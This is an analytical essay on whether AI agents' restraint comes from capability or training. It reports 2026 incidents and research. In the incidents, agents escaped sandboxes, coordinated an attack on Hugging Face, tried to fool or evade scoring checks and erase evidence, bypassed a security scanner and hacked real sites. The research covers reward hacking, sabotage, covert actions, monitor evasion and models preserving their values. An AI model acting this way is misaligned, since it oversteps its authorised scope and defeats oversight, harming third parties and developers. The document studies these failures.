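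### Two tests that disagree about GPT-6 Astra

AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. The Next Web reported that month that, with the classifiers off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Everything in the test, including the targets, was simulated.

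OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. It measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the model's launch, reports results of 48.2% for Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0% for Astra.

Part of the disagreement may arise because AISI counted only completed attacks on out-of-scope targets, not failed attempts. A more skilful model can therefore get a worse result without being any more inclined to overstep. To use invented figures, if both models tried in 30% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, they would complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, which is close to what AISI found. Astra might equally have tried more often, and the completed attacks alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

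OpenAI's result has a different weakness. The company built its test in response to a failure it had already seen, described below, and had a strong reason to prevent that failure in its next model. Astra's score of zero may therefore show that it had learned how to behave in this kind of situation without learning to respect scope in general. AISI tested a pre-release version, which may have differed from the one OpenAI scored, but the zero is still not enough to conclude that Astra stays within scope wherever it works.

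Tests of ordinary work are closer to the paperclip order. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks like those OpenAI staff give to Codex. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour, a category that covers more than exceeding scope. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra was also significantly less likely to take harmful steps in realistic browsing and office tests, such as making unauthorised transactions, losing data, taking excessive access or getting round controls.

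A test of this size can detect rare behaviour that AISI's would miss. If a model oversteps once in every 1,000 tasks, there is about an 89% chance that 122 runs will include no cases, while 54,000 tasks should produce about 54. Halving the number of flags is an improvement if the simulation resembles real work. But it is only a comparison between two models, so a customer can't tell from it how often either one oversteps. OpenAI also warns that evaluation awareness limits its results. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in a real job.

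### Why did hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face?

OpenAI built its scope test after the largest incident of the year. In July 2026 it ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

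*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

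OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. A sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet and away from one another. Agents disobeyed the instruction and also got past the sandbox.

Many of the agents recognized in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for agents that had concluded that the attack was an intended part of the task, and found none.

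This is stronger evidence than METR's earlier questioning of o3, which showed only that the model could recognise its cheating when asked. In these passages, agents noted the limit while deciding what to do and then crossed it, which is hard to explain as simple misunderstanding. Written reasoning may still be an incomplete record of how a model reaches a decision, and OpenAI's overview of Astra calls for ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their reasoning.

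Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
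| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out work assigned by another agent | 25 |
| Get the target software reset | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Almost all of the agents aimed to learn how OpenAI would score their work. Two-thirds also aimed to get infrastructure or credentials in general, the kind of all-purpose means that instrumental convergence predicts agents will seek. The agents were trying to pass a test, and none of these aims requires a more ambitious final goal.

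### Agents that weren't sure they had finished

The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without using the specified weakness, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted these flags. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI hadn't implemented this check, but the agents spent days trying to learn how it worked, fool it or remove evidence from their own records.

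This resembles Bostrom's recounting machine. The agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they took increasingly drastic action because they doubted it would count. Their doubt was much greater than the machine's and rested on a mistake, but a modest task still led to drastic actions, much as the theory describes.

Faulty tasks made agents more likely to look for ways to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that agents cannot exploit 30 to 40% of the targets in the specified way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these targets. On Tarsney's reasoning, an agent with an impossible task loses nothing if a risky plan fails.

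One agent considered further tampering with the scoring when it was already more than 90% confident in the flag it had worked out. It estimated that the tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and that the chance of wrecking its own task was perhaps more than 20%. It dropped the plan to protect its score, though from the outside this would have looked like restraint.

Other agents ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to gather information for agents with different tasks, which is harder to predict from a theory of self-interested agents. One agreed to a final experiment while it still had a very large budget left, though it thought its chance of passing was already close to zero. A researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)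 adds that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident.

A few agents did hold back. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), but it did not object to attacking the company's servers. These agents could evidently recognise ethical limits and sometimes acted on them, but Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. In all the transcripts they searched, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

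### Seven hundred out of how many?

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were a small minority. They made up 3.5% of the agents if there were 20,000, and less than 1% if there were 80,000.

Those percentages may overstate the agents' restraint. Most agents never used the message board, so they never saw the credentials and methods that others were sharing there. Of the 533 agents that were using the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% joined in.

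But 90% isn't a rate for agents in general either. Agents tended to find the board while already looking for a way to cheat, and those that arrived later saw hundreds of others attacking. An agent that meets such an opportunity alone, with a task it can finish, might be far less inclined to take it, but these figures aren't enough to calculate how much less.

The investigation had several limitations. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected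 some drafting and redaction decisions. One reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

The investigators also didn't examine how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

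OpenAI stresses that the agents ran without its production safeguards, including its cyber safeguards and automatic review of actions, and argues that these would have identified the attack as unsafe. This is relevant to how worried its customers should be, but the agents would still have attempted the attack even if the safeguards had caught it.

### A spreadsheet and a post meant for Slack

The earliest warning came on 8 May, when, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent's sandbox blocked the internet and it couldn't open the files. The agent could have reported that the files were missing, as an assistant should under OpenAI's published rules when it can't finish within its scope. Instead, it kept looking for a way to reach them and tried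 to break into an internal service. The attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had got online through the same service.

Broken links and missing files are part of everyday work, so this case makes it harder to dismiss the later ones as products of hacking exercises. OpenAI describes a block on internet access but doesn't mention a written instruction to stay offline, so the agent may have treated the block as a fault rather than a limit. A human employee would probably have known which it was, or asked.

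OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two more cases, from limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In the first, the model was trying to beat a speed record for training a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the record's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model followed those instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and posted the results publicly.

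Conflicting instructions explain why the model tried to post on GitHub, but not why it broke through a barrier to do so. Other participants had used the model's method by the time OpenAI closed the submission, so the company couldn't fully undo the disclosure.

Earlier models had given up on the public submission. OpenAI says these models would stop and return to the user when they met a barrier of this kind. They looked better behaved, but they were also less persistent and hadn't found the weakness. As with agents that fail ScopeBench's tasks, their good behaviour may have come partly from a lack of ability.

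In the second case, the model was solving a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to obtain them. When a security scanner blocked its attempt, it found a way past the scanner and said that it was doing so, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. It had clearly recognized the barrier, and OpenAI mentions no fault in the task. The model's openness helps somewhat, because a user who read the comments could have stopped it, but people use such models partly to avoid reading everything they write over several days.

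OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so some overstepping may be closer to forgetting limits than to ignoring them. If so, a system could keep to a wire budget at first and lose track of it later. The *BioBlue* experiments suggested that roughly this might happen when a system has several targets at once. Forgetting wouldn't explain the scanner case, in which the model described the barrier as it went around it.

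OpenAI paused the model, changed its training and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can halt it. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after. When it replayed situations where the model had gone wrong before, the new safeguards missed only incidents that the company judged low in severity. In one of these, the model tried without good reason to enter computing environments that belonged to other employees.

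It is hard to know how much of this better record is due to the model, because the monitor enforces limits from outside. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the day it concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Its statement covered monitored internal use, whereas those agents had been running in an evaluation with fewer safeguards. The better record may therefore not hold in other settings.

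Developers may also miss cases. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an evaluation in which agents were already misusing internal software, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. AISI is now reviewing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. Public incidents therefore don't include every failure, and they don't show how often systems stayed within their limits.

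### When an agent doesn't know where it is

Sometimes the cause was almost entirely a flaw in the test. Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for OpenAI, asked several models to find hidden information in a simulated environment. It told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one test, the name of the fictional target happened to match a real web address. OpenAI reports that the model broke into the real website, apparently through a basic weakness, and then found and used credentials to operate it.

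The limit was the edge of the simulation, and Irregular had given the model false information about where that was. OpenAI says the model mistook the real site for part of the exercise. If so, it didn't knowingly exceed its scope, and the case is weak evidence of whether it would have respected a limit it could see. But a system that is willing to stay in scope can still do harm if it doesn't know what it is acting on. A more suspicious model might have checked whether the site was real before breaking in.

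Irregular found related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. Separately, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Here too, the models may have mistaken real organisations for simulated ones. The configuration errors explain only how the models could reach real organisations, not whether they reasoned that the targets were simulated, which could differ between the three cases.

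AISI's exercise falls between this case and the Hugging Face attack. Its agents were meant to have internet access and knew which networks they could attack, but they may have believed the people they deceived were fictional. The Hugging Face agents named a real company, noted that the user hadn't authorised them to touch it, and carried on. That makes theirs the clearest failure of self-restriction of the three cases, even though their tasks were often faulty.

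In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving the model shows that OpenAI took the failures seriously, but not how often they occurred. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 0.0% on OpenAI's scope test.

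## Does restraint come with capability or with training?

Most agents in AISI's 2026 exercise kept to their task. A capable model may understand its task, and the people who set it, well enough to see where to stop. Or its developers may have trained it to stop, in which case an equally capable model with different training might carry on. Observing commercial models won't show which explanation is right, because capability and training usually change together.

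OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses whether a capable enough model could work out the right behaviour from a short goal such as being helpful and safe. OpenAI sees some truth in this, since its rules once advised models to show their working on hard calculations, and current models learn to do so through reinforcement learning. But it argues that intelligence alone doesn't settle how to trade off values. For example, a paperclip machine can't work out through intelligence alone whether the firm would rather have its clips by noon or save $5 on wire.

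This is a good reason to write limits down, but it concerns which limits are right, not whether a model will respect them.

### What developers train for

OpenAI introduced its rule on scope on 12 September 2025, as its models were starting to act as agents. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare the model to a consultant who may do only what the client has agreed to. The September update also added a rule called "No other objectives", which covers several of the means on Bostrom's list. Under this rule, a model must not adopt self-preservation, avoiding shutdown, or gathering computing power, credentials or other resources as goals. It may consider them only as means of following its instructions.

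On its own, that exception would allow much of what Bostrom worried about, but the scope rule bans acquiring resources without explicit authorisation, which rules out most of it.

Other rules deal with limits that users leave unstated. In OpenAI's example, a user is having trouble with a colleague. The model may suggest what to say, but it must never contact the colleague on its own initiative. It should also prefer actions it can undo. Unless its instructions say otherwise, it should treat the effects of its actions as real even when it is probably in a test, so an agent that believed the strangers in AISI's exercise were fictional characters should still not have deceived them.

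OpenAI reorganised its rules around five values on 29 October 2026 but kept the limits on agents. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model booking a business trip proposes a $4,000 ceiling and a 24-hour deadline, and it may not exceed either. In another, a user wants a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, and the model may not invent a death in the family.

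One change loosened the written rules. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, so users can explicitly override it. Previously, neither users nor developers could. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but mentions an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. The change could matter most for third parties, because a firm can accept risks to its own money but not to other people's machines. Minimising harm is still one of the five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

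Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on character than on rules. Its first priority is for Claude to be "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI and includes not seeking or keeping power in unauthorised ways. It attributes most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. Greater capability should improve knowledge and perhaps wisdom, but it has no obvious effect on harmful values.

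According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude writes conversations in which the constitution might be relevant and responses that fit it, and ranks possible responses. Anthropic can use all of these to train later models. Anthropic explains its reasons to Claude because it wants the model to apply broad principles in new situations.

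In tests OpenAI has published, its newer models follow its rules better than its older ones, which it believes reflects real progress in alignment. But the newer models are also more capable, so either capability or training could explain the trend. OpenAI adds that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Experiments that change a model's training while keeping its capability roughly constant are more informative.

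### Changing conduct but not capability

Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples, can change how a model behaves without teaching it much. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They asked the fine-tuned model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

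The researchers also fine-tuned the model on secure code. It stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the misbehavior. They then kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same flawed code but again stayed well behaved, so the apparent motive for supplying the code made the difference.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They could predict how well aligned models' answers would be after the narrow fine-tuning from the models' internal activity on each question beforehand, so fine-tuning seems to build on something already present in the model. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong run that fitted the narrow examples equally well and behaved better overall.

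These results count against the claim that understanding guarantees restraint. Training on 6,000 pieces of faulty code changed GPT-4o's answers, though nothing in that code should have removed its understanding of what people want. However, the experiment mainly measured what the model said, and a model that talks about ruling the world may still stay within a wire budget when it carries out a task.

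*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, came closer to testing actions. The researchers gave a pre-trained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, chosen because they allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

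Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Rewording the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

As with the insecure code, the context of the act mattered more than the act itself. A model rewarded for cheating against its makers' wishes may learn to ignore those wishes more generally. If it has permission to cheat, it may learn only that cheating is allowed in that setting. By the same reasoning, a developer that accidentally rewards agents for getting round one limit could make them less likely to respect other limits.

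Rewording the prompt may not fully remove emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide it behind contextual triggers, so a model might behave well until one appears.

Training can also increase restraint. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of principles before acting, with the aim of reducing covert actions such as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. In tests unlike the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

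Greater capability probably doesn't explain such large drops in covert actions after a short round of training. But the trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers edited out these remarks, covert actions became more common, so the models may have behaved better partly because they thought they were being observed. The training also targeted concealment, but a model can exceed its limits openly. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, told its user that it was bypassing a security scanner.

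### A more careful check on capability

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether models could be trained to behave better without losing capability. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including power seeking, reward hacking and deception. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's score on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following.

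They measured progress on each benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has achieved (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or half, of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the product of the three shares, so a method that improved two and left the third unchanged scored zero. This gave the agents little reason to fix one kind of bad behaviour and neglect the rest.

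For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which is a reason for caution about any model that excels on a single test of restraint.

The small models had no more capable system to imitate, because the rules barred the agents from training them on the agents' own answers or those of any larger model. Of the methods used, 74% drew on the small model's own outputs. The small models could apparently already behave better some of the time, and training made this more common. This kind of restraint can therefore increase without a matching increase in capability.

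Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some training on alignment-related data, so Sonnet 5's examples don't account for the whole 65%.

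Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the three capability tests could have missed a loss of other skills. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters for agents because MacDiarmid and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat and to misbehave more widely.

The automated researchers sometimes broke their own rules. Chen and colleagues found cheating in the work on 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. A monitor caught these cases. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about honest mistakes that neither people nor AI systems notice, which could leave developers wrongly confident that they had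 aligned a model.

### Do larger models show more restraint?

If capability brought restraint, larger models should generally show more of it. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for trends in the stated preferences of 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, then used the answers to calculate each outcome's utility, a number representing how strongly the model favours it.

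Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, the chance of a circular preference, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, was below 1%. Larger models were also more likely to choose their highest-utility option when they could answer freely. The largest did so more than 60% of the time, whereas Bostrom's strict maximiser would always do so.

The researchers then added outcomes in which a model's own preferences would later reverse. Suppose a model strongly prefers A to B but only slightly prefers C to D. If it also prefers to keep its values, it should rate a future reversal of the first preference as worse than a reversal of the second. Larger models showed this pattern more strongly. Mazeika and colleagues call the trend concerning, but say it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

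This tendency to hold on to existing values could strengthen either restraint or the lack of it, depending on what the model values. It would make a model that has learned to overstep harder to correct, but it would also help a model that has learned to stay within limits resist being corrupted.

Some of the results on power are more encouraging. The researchers labelled outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and whether that power was coercive. More capable models were generally more averse to coercive power, though there were exceptions. Models moderately favoured non-coercive power, and that preference didn't change with capability. The result on non-coercive power is probably more relevant to the paperclip scenario, because an agent that exceeds its scope is more likely to gather money or access than to use force.

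All of this evidence consists of models' answers to questions, which may not match their behavior. o3 could answer correctly that its plan went against the user's intention and still cheat. Also, if developers gave their larger models more safety training, a trend across models would partly reflect that training.

### Overstepping without a wrong goal

A system might also break a limit erratically, with no settled aim of breaking it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones with a standard formula:

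error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Suppose the firm repeatedly tells two agents to spend exactly $20 on wire. One agent always spends $30. Its bias is 10 and its variance is 0, so its error, which is bias squared plus variance, is 100. The other spends $10 half the time and $30 the other half. Its average is correct, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 100. Both agents have the same error, but only the first behaves as if it had the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

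The researchers measured this share for several models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each item. The models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions need more thought, but longer attempts at the same question also had more incoherent errors than shorter ones, even though accuracy was similar.

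In one family of models, larger versions made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The larger versions made fewer errors on both. A more capable agent might therefore exceed its budget by mistake less often, but those mistakes might be harder to predict.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They seemed to learn the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If the same is true of agents, an agent that has learned its limits could still exceed them on a long task.

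Averaging several attempts reduces random error. The average of ten independent answers has a tenth of the variance of one answer, but the same bias. This helps with an exam question, but not when a system is spending a firm's money, because the first attempt may empty the account before there are others to average.

The study's tasks had clear right answers, so the developers' measure of success was rarely wrong. Hägele and colleagues warn that when training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting consistent error could dominate as models become more capable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description better than they fit random failure, since almost all of them were trying to learn how OpenAI would score their work.

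### Restraint learned from human text

The experiments show that training can greatly change how much restraint a model has, but a model may also learn some restraint as it becomes more capable. A language model becomes capable largely by predicting human writing, which is full of contracts, work instructions, complaints about overspending and stories about people who went too far. To predict it well, the model has to learn what people consider part of someone's job and what they consider overstepping. On this view, capability doesn't imply restraint, but a model may gain both together because it learns them from the same text.

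Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, even across model families, and they suggest overlapping pre-training data as a cause. Shared text could also explain the growing aversion to coercive power, which people mostly condemn in their writing, but so could similar safety training.

The results of the fine-tuning experiments also depend on what the models had already learned. GPT-4o responded differently to fine-tuning on insecure code written for a class than on insecure code given to unsuspecting users, though nobody had explained the difference during fine-tuning. Sonnet 5 needed about 2,400 examples to change an early version of Opus 4.8, whereas Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat. The two projects had different aims and starting points, but a small number of examples may be enough when a model has already learned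 much about the behaviour its trainers want.

Human writing describes embezzlers and ambitious executives as well as careful employees, and a model that can predict all of them has learned how each would act. Models also don't always acquire modest preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o implicitly valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Models seem to learn many possible ways of behaving in pre-training, and later training makes some of them much more likely.

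This kind of restraint might also fall behind as capability grows. Reinforcement learning on programming problems can make a model much better at finding solutions without teaching it anything more about other people's property. If more of a system's capability comes from such training and less from human text, we have less reason to expect restraint to grow with capability. Kruel and Loosemore hoped that understanding itself would produce restraint. What a model learns from human text may give developers a helpful starting point, but they could still remove it with further training.

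### How to tell them apart

Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing capability and training independently. The predictions below are for models that are able to overstep.

| Experiment | If restraint comes with capability | If restraint comes with training |
|---|---|---|
| Train models of several sizes in the same way, with nothing about scope | Larger models overstep less | Larger models overstep as much or more |
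| Fine-tune restrained models to overstep | More capable models are harder to change, or lose skill as they change | Models change easily and keep their skills |
| Add reinforcement learning that rewards only results | Restraint survives or grows | Restraint weakens |
| Set a kind of limit that the training never covered | Models respect it about as well as familiar limits | Models respect it less |

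Existing work comes closest to the second experiment. A few thousand examples changed GPT-4o's conduct, which is evidence for training as the explanation. A full test would also compare models of different sizes and measure what they do with a budget or a set of permissions. For the third experiment, Anthropic's study shows that reinforcement learning can do harm when the tasks allow cheating. It provides less evidence about tasks where a model can score well only by doing the work properly.

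Researchers could separate the influence of human text from that of capability by training two models to the same level of skill, with most discussion of duties, permission and excess removed from one model's data. If that model overstepped more, the difference would come from the text, since the two would be equally capable. The experiment would be hard to do cleanly, because ideas about what people may and may not do appear in almost everything people write. Removing enough of them might also make the model worse at working with people, so the two would no longer be equally capable.
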